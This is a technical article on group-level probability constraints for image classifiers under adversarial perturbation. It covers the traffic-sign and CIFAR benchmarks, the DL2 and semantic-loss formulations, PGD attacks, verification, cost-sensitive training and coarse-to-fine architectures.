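# Group-level output constraints for image classifiers under adversarial perturbation

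## Traffic signs, class groups and perturbation balls

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A group constraint requires the total probability of each group of related classes, such as all speed-limit signs, to be close to either 0 or 1. This requirement usually covers every slightly altered copy of an image as well as the original, because small changes, some too faint for a person to notice, can completely change a network's output.

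The constraint dates from 2019, and much of the later work on it uses German traffic signs. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, explain its appeal with a 100 km/h sign: if the classifier must err, it is better to mistake the sign for another speed limit than for something unrelated, such as a stop sign. This preference is rough, since a 30 km/h sign read as 120 km/h also stays within the group.

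### From logits to a group probability

The last layer of a classifier computes one real number per class, the logit, which may be negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_n into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit doesn't change them. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

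The group probability s_g is the sum of p_k over the classes k in group g. A hypothetical five-class classifier illustrates this.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit 30 km/h | 4.0 | 54.598 | 0.566 |
| limit 50 km/h | 3.5 | 33.115 | 0.343 |
| limit 80 km/h | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.077 |
| no passing | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| stop | −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.004 |

The three speed limits together have a group probability of 0.566 + 0.343 + 0.077 = 0.986. The classifier assigns its prediction, 30 km/h, a probability of only 0.566, but uncertainty about which of the three limits the sign shows does not lower the group probability. Since an exponential is never zero, a group probability never reaches 0, and it reaches 1 only if the group contains every class, so any constraint on it needs a tolerance.

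### The German benchmark and its groups

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) is a public collection of 51,840 images in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) took the images from about ten hours of daytime video they recorded on German roads in March, October and November 2010. A camera in a passing car captures the same sign repeatedly. The researchers dropped signs with fewer than 30 images and classes with fewer than nine remaining signs, then kept 30 evenly spaced images of each sign that was left. The collection therefore shows only a little over 1,700 physical signs. They range in size from 15 × 15 to 222 × 193 pixels, and many of the images have blur, reflections or low contrast.

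Half of the data form a basic training set, a quarter a validation set and a quarter the test set, which holds 12,630 images. All images of one physical sign went into the same part, because near-copies of training images would otherwise have turned up in the test. A textbook from the publisher Packt counts 39,209 images in the full training set, which includes the validation images. (The two counts add up to one image fewer than 51,840.)

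The classes differ widely in size, and a third of all images show speed-limit signs. Any score computed as an unweighted fraction of test images therefore depends heavily on these signs, and a classifier can do badly on a rare class with little effect on the score.

Stallkamp and colleagues also sorted the signs into six subsets by kind and compared where errors occurred. For the human participants and all but one of the programs, errors clustered among the speed limits and the triangular danger signs. Most of these errors confused two signs in the same subset, getting the general shape right but the number or icon wrong. Speed limits accounted for more than 70% of the human errors. The best program, a committee of convolutional networks, labelled 99.46% of the test images correctly, against 99.22% for the best human. Because classifiers' errors on ordinary photographs already tend to stay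 within a group, altered photographs are the harder test of a group constraint.

For their experiments with the constraint, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, defined four groups in an appendix.

| Group | Members include |
|---|---|
| Speed limits | 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 km/h; end of the 80 km/h limit |
| Prohibitions | no passing; no passing for trucks; no way; end of no passing; end of no passing for trucks |
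| Mandatory actions | turn right ahead; turn left ahead; ahead only; straight or right; straight or left; keep left; roundabout |
| Warnings | curve left; curve right; curve; bumps; narrow road; road work; pedestrians; children crossing; wild animals crossing |

The four groups contain roughly thirty of the 43 classes. Stop, yield and priority road belong to none of them. The constraint affects a stop sign only indirectly, because any probability assigned to "stop" is missing from the four groups. Signs that end a restriction are grouped with the restriction they end, so "80 km/h" and "end of 80 km/h" are in the same group.

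In the 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues changed to six groups: speed limits, other prohibitory signs, derestriction signs (which lift an earlier restriction), mandatory signs, danger signs and unique signs. These groups have the same names as the six subsets from 2012, which divide up the whole dataset, so the six group probabilities for an image add up to 1. The probabilities for the four groups used in 2023 can add up to less than 1, and to almost 0 for a clear stop sign. Percentages measured with the two sets of groups are not directly comparable.

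### All small changes at once

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. To make "slightly" exact, researchers fix a perturbation ball around an image x:

B(x; ε) = all valid images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the ball's radius. Pixel values usually run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Flinkow and colleagues (2024) used a radius of 16/255 for GTSRB, which allows each colour value of each pixel to rise or fall by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. The ball is a cube, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) call it an ε-cube in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. They note that it suits images better than language, because every point near an image is also an image, while a ball around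 the numerical code of a sentence may contain no other sentence.

Such a ball contains too many images to check one by one. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Ignoring the limits at black and full brightness, each value has 33 settings (16 steps up, 16 down, or no change), so the ball holds 33 to the power of 3,072 images, a number with more than 4,600 digits.

The group constraint, with threshold δ, reads:

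For every x′ in B(x; ε) and every group g: s_g(x′) ≤ δ or s_g(x′) ≥ 1 − δ

For every image in the ball, each group's total probability must be at most δ or at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.02, no group's total may lie between 0.02 and 0.98. The constraint applies only to the total, so the probability within a group may be distributed among its classes in any way.

In the invented example, suppose "no passing" and "stop" are separate groups. The original image then meets the constraint at δ = 0.02, with group probabilities of 0.986 for the speed limits, 0.010 for "no passing" and 0.004 for "stop". Now suppose a small change to the image raises the logit for "no passing" from 0 to 1.5 without changing the other logits. The probability of the speed-limit group falls to 0.951 and that of "no passing" rises to 0.045. Both values lie in the forbidden range, so the constraint fails even though the classifier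 still predicts 30 km/h. A classifier that assigns 0.99 to the wrong group can also satisfy the constraint, because the formula does not include the true label.

### Searching the ball for a violation

An attack on the constraint is a search for some x′ in the ball at which it fails, a counterexample. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a constraint loss L, a number that is zero where the constraint holds and grows as the violation grows. From a starting point in the ball, the attack repeats one step many times:

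x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by the step size α in that direction. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the ball or the valid brightness range back inside. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks whether the constraint fails at the point reached, and may start again from another random point.

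Flinkow and colleagues credit Madry and colleagues with proposing PGD as an approximate way to find the worst point in the ball. It is approximate because the steps can end at a local maximum of the network's loss rather than the global one, cross a region where the gradient is nearly zero, or jump over a narrow region of violations. Success depends on the number of steps, the number of restarts and, above all, the step size. Auto-PGD, a variant by Croce and Hein, adjusts the step size during the search.

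### Four measures

The literature reports results using four percentages. Flinkow and colleagues adopted the first three in 2024 from definitions by Casadio and colleagues.

- *Prediction accuracy*: the share of test images to which the classifier gives the right class.
- *Constraint accuracy*: the share of test images for which the constraint holds at one random point of the ball. The 2023 experiments, which used no ball, measured it at the test images themselves.
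- *Constraint security*: the share of test images for which an attack finds no violation in the ball.
- *Verified satisfaction*: the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the constraint holds on the whole ball. A verifier is a program that reasons about all inputs in a region together, without trying them one by one.

Prediction accuracy measures only whether the predicted labels are correct. The other three metrics measure whether the constraint holds, and they differ in how much of the perturbation ball they cover.

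A random point is weak evidence because random changes mostly cancel out. The following calculation, which comes from none of these studies, shows the scale of the effect. Suppose the gap between two logits responds linearly to each of n pixel values, with the same strength c but in either direction. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the gap by ncε. If each value instead moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, the shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of cε√(n/3). The attacker's shift is therefore √(3n) standard deviations, or 96 for n = 3,072. The ratio is smaller for real networks, which are not linear and do not weight all pixels equally, but a random point will still rarely come close to the worst one.

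Flinkow and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested whether any output probability moved by more than 0.1 within a ball of radius 0.4. The outputs stayed within that limit for 79.41% of the test images at random points, but for 0.02% under attack.

An attack is stronger evidence than a random test, but its errors all run in one direction. When it reports a violation, anyone can feed the altered image to the classifier and confirm it. When it reports none, either the ball contains no violation or the search missed it. Constraint security can therefore overstate the share of images on which the constraint truly holds and can never understate it. Constraint accuracy has the same bias. For verified satisfaction the bias runs the other way, since a sound verifier never proves a false claim but may run out of time on a true one.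 For the same classifier, images and ball:

verified satisfaction ≤ true share ≤ constraint security

The true share cannot exceed constraint accuracy either, which provides a simple check on an attack. A competent attack should find violations at least as often as random sampling does. In the 2024 comparison, one network was trained on the CIFAR-10 photo dataset to respect similarities between classes (a cat is more like a dog than like a frog). It satisfied its constraint at 65.08% of random points but at 86.08% of the points the attack chose, so its true share was probably no higher than about 65%.

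An attack can overstate how often a network satisfies a property, as Flinkow and colleagues' results with the verifier Marabou on small MNIST networks show. They tested a simpler property than a group constraint, requiring the logit of the true class to stay at 3.0 or above throughout a ball of radius 0.4. For a network with ordinary training, the attack found no violation on 79.68% of the test images. Marabou examined 500 of those images, finished on every one and proved the property for none. For a second network, trained to satisfy the property, the attack found no violation on any test image. Marabou proved the property for 73 of 500 images and reached its 30-second limit on 144. Flinkow and colleagues report this result as 20.51%, which counts only the images on which Marabou finished; the share of all 500 is 14.6%. Marabou is a complete verifier, so given enough time it finds either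 a proof or a counterexample. The other 283 images should therefore each have had a violation that the attack missed.

A proof covers only the ball around one known image. Flinkow and colleagues point out that even if Marabou had succeeded on all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, the result would guarantee nothing about an image outside that set.

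## 2018 to 2019: the first constraint on summed class probabilities

Training a classifier usually means lowering its cross-entropy, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true class. Cross-entropy requires a label for every image and doesn't account for how the classes relate to one another. In the years before 2019, several research groups tried to supply knowledge of these relationships as logical rules, and the group constraint began as one of these rules. The researchers turned each rule into a second loss and added it to the cross-entropy.

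### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used rules in Boolean logic to constrain a network's outputs in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Each output stands for a statement that is either true or false, such as "this is a 6", and the rule specifies which combinations are allowed. For ordinary classification, the rule is that exactly one statement is true.

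Semantic loss treats every output probability p_i as the chance that a separate coin lands on "true". It is the negative logarithm of the chance that the coins, tossed independently, land in a combination that obeys the rule. For the exactly-one rule this gives, up to a constant factor:

L = −log( Σ_i p_i · Π_(j≠i) (1 − p_j) )

With three classes at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum in the brackets is 0.684 and the loss is 0.38. The loss is 0.81 when all three are at one third, and zero when one class is at 1 and the others are at 0. Softmax outputs always add up to 1, but because the imaginary coins are independent, the loss is zero only when the prediction is fully confident.

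This formula doesn't use the true label, so the loss also works on unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues tested it in semi-supervised training, where only some training images have labels.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Accuracy without semantic loss | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100 | 69.45% | 86.74% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 4,000 | 77.13% | 81.79% |
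| MNIST | all | 99.34% | 99.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | all | 90.96% | 90.92% |

Semantic loss improves accuracy substantially when labels are scarce, but not when every image is labelled. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a single run. Much of the gain seems to come from making predictions more confident in general. On MNIST with 100 labels, Xu and colleagues also tested entropy regularisation, an older penalty that discourages spread-out probabilities. It reached 96.27% accuracy, a gain of about 17.8 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for semantic loss.

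For harder rules, semantic loss helped even with full labels. In one task, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid. Semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed any valid path from 6.99% to 69.89%, but the share that matched the correct path rose only from 5.62% to 28.51%. At least 41% of the outputs were therefore valid paths but not the correct one.

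A Boolean formula can specify which classes are true, but not that a probability must be at least 0.98. This limit mattered to Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), who wanted the rules in *DL2* to cover numerical values, such as "output 1 is larger than output 2" or "these two outputs differ by less than a set amount". They also wanted the rules to work for networks that predict quantities as well as for classifiers. They criticised semantic loss for covering only output probabilities and for becoming intractable when a large rule involves many variables.

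They also wrote that earlier methods could not handle the group constraint. That is true of the constraint with its thresholds, but earlier methods could handle a similar constraint, though neither paper says so. A programmer could have put the group probabilities into the exactly-one formula as if they were outputs. The resulting loss would have no threshold and would reach zero only when one group had all the probability.

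### The translation rules of DL2

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic", is a differentiable logic, a set of rules that turns a logical formula into a loss that gradient descent can reduce. Its formulas compare numbers and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The numbers may be any quantities that the network computes, including sums of its outputs. Writing L(A) for the loss of formula A, the rules are:

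| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | ξ if a = b, otherwise 0 |
| A and B | L(A) + L(B) |
| A or B | L(A) · L(B) |
| not A | rewrite A without "not", then translate |

The constant ξ is positive; Fischer and colleagues set it to 1 and found that its value made little difference. Two further comparisons reduce to those in the table. An equality a = b becomes "a ≤ b and b ≤ a", with the loss |a − b|, and a strict inequality a < b becomes "a ≤ b and a ≠ b". Negations are also rewritten, so "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a", and "not (A and B)" becomes "(not A) or (not B)". Repeating such steps moves every "not" inwards until it applies to a single comparison, which can then be rewritten without it.

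Fischer and colleagues' first theorem states that the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. The proof follows the table from top to bottom. The loss max(a − b, 0) is zero exactly when a ≤ b, and the loss for a ≠ b is zero exactly when a and b differ. Losses are never negative, so a sum of two losses is zero only if both are zero, which matches "and". A product of two losses is zero exactly when at least one of them is zero, which matches "or". Every formula is built from these pieces, so the theorem holds for all formulas.

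A table in the 2025 paper *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* has the rules for "and" and "or" swapped. If "and" were a product, the loss would be zero whenever either part held, and the theorem would fail.

DL2 represents full truth as 0 and, according to Flinkow and colleagues, other degrees of truth as positive values up to infinity. Fuzzy logics instead use values between 0 and 1.

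### The loss for one group

For a single group with probability s, the constraint reads "s ≤ δ or s ≥ 1 − δ". The two comparisons have the losses max(s − δ, 0) and max(1 − δ − s, 0), and "or" multiplies them:

ℓ(s) = max(s − δ, 0) · max(1 − δ − s, 0)

The 2019 paper uses strict inequalities, which add a jump at the two points s = δ and s = 1 − δ. The jump has no slope, so it does not affect gradient descent, and the calculations below leave it out. These calculations follow from the translation rules and do not appear in the paper.

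At or below δ the first factor is zero, and at or above 1 − δ the second is. In both regions the loss is zero and flat. Between the thresholds both factors are positive, and multiplying them out gives:

ℓ(s) = (s − δ)(1 − δ − s) = s(1 − s) − δ(1 − δ)

The second term is a constant, so the slope is:

ℓ′(s) = 1 − 2s

The loss therefore peaks at s = 0.5, where it equals (0.5 − δ)², or 0.2304 for δ = 0.02. Gradient descent lowers a group probability between δ and 0.5 and raises one between 0.5 and 1 − δ. The slope is zero at exactly 0.5. It is steepest just inside the thresholds, where its magnitude is almost 0.96 for the same δ, so a group that narrowly violates the constraint gets a much stronger push than one in the middle of the forbidden range.

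The full constraint joins the group constraints with "and", so its loss is the sum of the group losses. For example, a classifier could have four groups that together contain all its classes, with δ set to 0.02.

| Group | Probability s | Loss ℓ(s) | Slope 1 − 2s | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicles | 0.55 | 0.2279 | −0.10 | up |
| people | 0.35 | 0.2079 | 0.30 | down |
| trees | 0.07 | 0.0455 | 0.86 | down |
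| fish | 0.03 | 0.0095 | 0.94 | down |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.4908 | | |

The total loss is about 0.491. Vehicles get the weakest push of the four when each group is taken alone, but the group probabilities cannot move alone, since they must add up to 1. To see what training does, give each group a score u_g, the logarithm of the sum of exp(z_k) over its classes. A softmax over these scores returns the group probabilities, and the chain rule gives:

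∂L/∂u_g = s_g · (ℓ′(s_g) − m), where m = Σ_h s_h · ℓ′(s_h)

In the example, m is 0.1384, and the derivatives are −0.131 for vehicles, 0.057 for people, 0.051 for trees and 0.024 for fish. Descent therefore raises the score of vehicles more than it lowers any other score. One step of size 1 on the four scores changes the probabilities to 0.595, 0.314, 0.063 and 0.028, and brings the loss to 0.464.

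The same formula shows when the flat top at 0.5 matters. If three groups have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the slope for the leading group is zero, but lowering the other two still raises its probability. If two groups have probabilities of 0.5 each and the rest have almost none, both slopes are zero and the constraint loss gives training no direction. Once either group gains a small lead, the loss increases that lead.

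When the groups cover all the classes and every group lies between the thresholds, the total simplifies further. For G groups it is:

L = 1 − Σ_g s_g² − G · δ(1 − δ)

Only the sum of squares depends on the image. It is small when the probability is spread over many groups and close to 1 when one group has nearly all of it. The first constraint on summed probabilities therefore works much like the confidence penalty that Xu and colleagues had used for comparison. The differences are that it uses groups instead of classes and stops pushing on a group's own probability below or above a threshold.

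DL2's loss also depends on how a constraint is written, whereas Xu and colleagues had proved that two formulas with the same meaning always have the same semantic loss. With four groups and δ = 0.02, the constraint is equivalent to "vehicles have at least 0.98, or people do, or trees do, or fish do". Translating this version gives the example a loss of 0.43 × 0.63 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.234 instead of 0.491, and a different gradient.

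Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, raise a related objection. Most translations of logical rules into losses guarantee only that zero loss means full satisfaction, which training hardly ever reaches, so a smaller loss need not bring the network closer to obeying the rule. This is hardly a problem for a single group, because between the thresholds ℓ(s) always falls as s approaches the nearer one. It is more of a problem for the sum over groups. Two groups at 0.5 each are both in the forbidden range and give a loss of 0.461, whereas four groups at 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 are all in that range but give a loss of only 0.192.

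### The CIFAR-100 experiment

CIFAR-100 contains small colour photographs in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five, such as the people group of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. In their survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022) write this kind of knowledge as Boolean rules such as "every shark is a fish", with separate outputs for "shark" and "fish". In the group constraint, "fish" has no separate output. Its probability is a sum that includes the probability of "shark", so the rule always holds. The group constraint instead requires the classifier to concentrate its probability in one group.

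Fischer and colleagues required each of the 20 group probabilities to be below a threshold or above 1 minus that threshold, which they describe only as small. They divided the training set into 20% labelled, 60% unlabelled and 20% validation images. As CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, this left 10,000 with labels, or about 100 per class. The network was VGG-16, a standard convolutional design. For every batch of labelled images the program drew one batch of unlabelled images and lowered a combined loss:

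cross-entropy on the labelled batch + 0.6 · group-constraint loss on the unlabelled batch

Training ran for 1,600 epochs (passes through the data), although the results were stable after about 400. The baseline used only cross-entropy on the labelled images. On the test images, adding the constraint raised prediction accuracy from 45.20% to 47.40% and constraint accuracy, the share of images that satisfied the constraint, from 74.80% to 90.85%.

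Fischer and colleagues imposed and measured the constraint on unaltered images, not on perturbation balls around them. DL2 can search a ball for violations during training, and the same paper does so for other constraints, but the formula for the group constraint includes no altered image to search for. The 90.85% figure therefore does not show what happens when someone changes the pixels.

Another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, suggests how much this can matter. It tested a rule about similar classes, for instance that an image of a car should have a larger logit for "truck" than for "dog". A network with ordinary training satisfied the rule for 93.67% of images when it applied only to the images themselves, and for 50.47% when it applied to balls of radius 0.3 around them. The version for balls also required a larger gap between the logits (1.0 instead of 0.01), so the balls account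 for only part of the drop.

The gain in prediction accuracy is modest, at 220 of the 10,000 test images, or 2.2 percentage points. It is probably not due to chance in the choice of test images, because a rough calculation gives a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points for the difference. Fischer and colleagues give only one figure per method, so it is unknown how much the result would vary between training runs.

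It is also unclear how much the groups themselves contributed to the gain of 2.2 points. The baseline did not use the unlabelled images, and the experiment did not test a plain confidence penalty on them. Given how much such a penalty helped on MNIST, the gain may come more from making confident predictions on 30,000 extra images than from knowing that classes such as boy and man belong to the same group.

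### Whether the errors became milder

Fischer and colleagues say in their introduction that they show DL2 can make misclassifications less severe, so that a boy is mistaken for a man instead of a bicycle. Their experiment did not measure severity, because neither prediction accuracy nor constraint accuracy distinguishes mild errors from severe ones. A direct test would have counted group-level errors (predictions in a different group from the true class) with and without the constraint.

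With DL2, 90.85% of the test images satisfied the constraint but only 47.40% were classified correctly, so at least 43.45% satisfied it while being misclassified. For the baseline, the corresponding minimum is 29.6%. Based on the published results, these misclassified images could all be boys classified as men, or all be boys classified as bicycles with near-total confidence.

The gradient does not favour the milder error either, because it strengthens whichever group leads. Suppose the image in the four-group example shows a boy. The correct group, people, has a probability of 0.35, and vehicles lead with 0.55. The constraint loss then lowers the probability of people and raises that of vehicles. If nothing opposes it, the process ends with a confident group-level error and a loss of zero. If people had led, the same loss would have helped by raising the probability of the correct group.

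The argument that errors will be milder therefore depends on the leading group usually being correct. Training with cross-entropy on the labelled images makes this more likely, and predicting the correct group is easier than predicting the correct class. But the constraint loss does not help choose the group.

Li and colleagues use the term "shortcut satisfaction" for a related failure, in which the network obeys a rule in the same easy way for all inputs. In their example, the training images of the digit 6 have no labels. Instead, the network is trained with the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. They report that with existing methods such as DL2, the network tends to satisfy the rule by not classifying any rotated image as a 9, so it never learns to recognise a 6.

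The group constraint has an even simpler shortcut, which is to give "people" a probability of 0.99 for every image. This satisfies the constraint everywhere at δ = 0.02. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes such trivial solutions as a particular problem in semi-supervised training, where the rules provide most of the supervision. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the labelled batches discouraged this solution, and the rise in prediction accuracy suggests that the network did not adopt it. The published figures would not show milder forms, in which the network becomes confident of the wrong group on difficult images.

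A later experiment did measure accuracy by group. In *MultiplexNet*, Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network, a Wide ResNet, on CIFAR-100 with all training images labeled. They compared ordinary training with training that added a DL2 loss for a version of the group constraint.

| Training | Right class | Right group | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 75.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
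| With the DL2 loss | 75.3% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Group accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, little more than the stated uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.1. The share of errors that fell outside the correct group can be calculated from the table, assuming that every prediction of the correct class also counts as the correct group. With the constraint, the network made slightly fewer errors, but the share outside the group stayed at about 64% (15.7 of 24.7 percentage points, compared with 16.0 of 25.0 without it). Ordinary training already kept more errors within the correct group than chance would, since about 96% would fall outside it if wrong predictions were spread evenly over the other 99 classes.

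This is weak evidence about the 2019 claim. The constraint helps less when every image is labelled, as the semantic-loss results had already indicated. Hoernle and colleagues also made the constraint stricter when they rewrote it to suit their own method, replacing the requirement on a group's total probability with one on each of its classes. Every class in the leading group must be more probable than all classes outside the group combined, by a factor of 19 if the required group probability is 0.95. A classifier that gives "maple" 0.97, the other four trees 0.005 each and everything else 0.01 in total meets the original constraint, because the trees add up to 0.99. It fails the stricter one, which would require at least 0.19 for each tree.

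## 2018 to 2022: protecting groups of classes by cost, hierarchy and architecture

The 2019 group constraint does not use the true label, so a classifier can satisfy it while confidently choosing the wrong group. Between 2018 and 2022, several other research teams also tried to keep errors among harmless classes, but their methods used the label. Some assigned a penalty to each confusion between two classes. Others split the classifier into a coarse part and a fine part, or made it check the shape or colour of a sign separately. These teams also tested their methods on altered images, which the 2019 CIFAR-100 experiment did not include.

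### Attacks that aim at another group

Classifiers seldom mistake an ordinary photograph for something of a completely different kind. In *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022), one network sorted photographs into ten broad kinds, such as birds and cars, with 96.52% accuracy, while another sorted them into 253 finer classes with 71.18% accuracy. This suggests that most of the second network's errors stayed within the right kind.

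Many attacks also tend to keep the wrong answer in the same group as the true class, at least when the group is broad. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that classifiers mistook 90.6% of the attacked photographs of organisms for another organism. Organisms make up 410 of the 1,000 classes, so wrong answers picked at random would be another organism about 41% of the time.

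Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that such figures can mislead. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into six animals and four vehicles and ran a PGD attack with a radius of 8/255 on an ordinary network. The attack, which counts any wrong class as a success, caused the network to misclassify every test image, but 79.73% of the images were still assigned to a class in the right group.

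They then aimed the attack at the other group. For each image, the program tries each class outside the true group as the target. Each PGD step lowers the cross-entropy with the target as the label, which makes the target more probable. The attack succeeds as soon as one target works. Under this attack, the share of images still assigned a class in the right group fell from 79.73% to zero.

Group-level robustness figures therefore mean little unless the attack targets other groups. Such an attack takes a lot of computation because each CIFAR-100 image has 95 possible target classes outside its own group, and Ma and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) compared 20 methods, 19 of them new, for forcing misclassification into another group. Its example of the danger is a driving system that mistakes a cat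 for a 120 km/h minimum-speed sign.

### A price for each confusion

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a cost matrix C instead of groups. The entry C_jk is the harm that results if an attacker makes the classifier label an image of class j as class k. The costs can differ by direction because, for example, classifying a malicious program as harmless does more damage than the reverse.

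Their training method builds on earlier work by Wong and Kolter. For an image of class j, it computes a number J_k for every other class k. This number is a guaranteed lower bound, over the whole perturbation ball, on the logit of j minus the logit of k. If J_k is positive, no image in the ball can make the classifier prefer k to j. The loss for one image is, in simplified form:

cross-entropy + α · log(1 + Σ_k C_jk · exp(−J_k))

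The constant α sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. A confusion with a cost of 0 drops out of the sum. If only one confusion has a nonzero cost, and that cost is 1, the logarithm is 0.13 when J_k is 2 and 2.13 when J_k is −2. Raising the cost to 10 increases the second value to 4.32. Zhang and Evans average this term within each class before adding up the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

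They compared their networks with one they trained by the older method, which treats all confusions alike. The percentages below are the shares of test images for which a costly confusion could not be ruled out. The radius was 0.2 for MNIST digits and 2/255 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Costly confusions | Number, out of 90 | All confusions alike | With cost matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
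| any other digit read as 1 | 9 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| odd digit read as any other digit | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| animal read as vehicle | 24 | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| vehicle read as animal | 24 | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The benefit is largest when few confusions matter, because training does not have to prevent the others. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall, and on CIFAR-10 the error rate dropped from 31.80% to about 27% in the two tasks with animals and vehicles. Part of this drop may be due to the new loss, which includes the cross-entropy on unaltered images while the older one does not.

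The last two rows show that groups are a special case of a cost matrix. A designer enters 1 for every pair of classes from different groups and 0 for every pair within a group. Zhang and Evans trained a separate network for each direction, so their table does not show how well one network would resist attacks in both directions.

This kind of protection still differs from the group constraint because it depends on the order of the logits, not the sum of the probabilities. Suppose a picture of a cat gives "cat" a logit of 2.0, each of the four vehicles a logit of 1.9 and the other animals almost no probability. The picture passes the test of Zhang and Evans because "cat" beats every vehicle, although the vehicles together have a probability of 0.78. In another respect, their test is stricter than a count of group-level errors, because an image fails if "truck" beats "cat" anywhere in the ball,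 even if "dog" beats both and the prediction is still an animal.

### One coarse network and several fine ones

Ma and colleagues changed the architecture. In their design, a coarse network assigns a probability c_g to each group g. Each group also has its own fine network, which distributes a total of 1 over the classes in that group. If h_k is the share that class k receives, its final probability is

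p_k = c_g · h_k

The group probability follows at once:

s_g = Σ_(k in g) c_g · h_k = c_g · Σ_(k in g) h_k = c_g

The coarse network therefore outputs the group probability directly, and bounding it requires no summing over classes. In the traffic-sign example from the first section, the coarse network would output 0.986 for the speed limits. The fine network for speed limits would output 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078 for the three signs, and multiplying each by 0.986 gives the probabilities in the original table. Ma and colleagues did not impose thresholds on these outputs, but a method that enforced the group constraint in such a design could ignore the fine networks. For German traffic signs with the six groups of 2024, this would mean checking a network with six outputs instead of 43.

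The predicted class can still fall outside the group that the coarse network rates most likely. Suppose the coarse network gives people a probability of 0.55 and vehicles 0.45. If the fine network for people spreads its probability evenly over five classes, each ends up with 0.11. If the fine network for vehicles gives "bus" 0.9, "bus" ends up with 0.405 and becomes the predicted class. An attacker can exploit this, which may explain a result from Ma and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the system assigned 29.96% of images to a class in the right group after an attack on the coarse network alone, but only 25.80% after an attack of equal length on the whole system.

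The split alone does not make a classifier robust. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the aimed attack changed the predicted group of every test image, as it had for a single network. Ma and colleagues therefore trained all the parts on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. They also tried TRADES, a variant that penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and its attacked copy. The table gives the share of images on which the aimed attack failed at a radius of 8/255.

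| Dataset | Groups | Training | Single network | Coarse and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | adversarial | 72.00% | 79.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | TRADES | 79.76% | 81.23% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | 5 | adversarial | 42.20% | 52.32% |
| 25 classes of CIFAR-100 | 5 | TRADES | 48.04% | 58.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | adversarial | 24.00% | 24.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | TRADES | 28.80% | 28.90% |

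The split design does better with two or five groups, by a wide margin in three of the four cases. With 20 groups, the advantage nearly disappears. Ma and colleagues call the improvement on CIFAR-100 significant, but it amounts to four of 1,000 images in one case and one in the other, and each percentage has a sampling error of about 1.4 points.

With adversarial training, the design was also less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. It put 66.23% of them in the right group and 48.53% in the right class, compared with 69.81% and 58.62% for the single network. The 21 small networks together have about four times as many parameters as the single network, so the lower accuracy is not obviously due to a lack of overall capacity.

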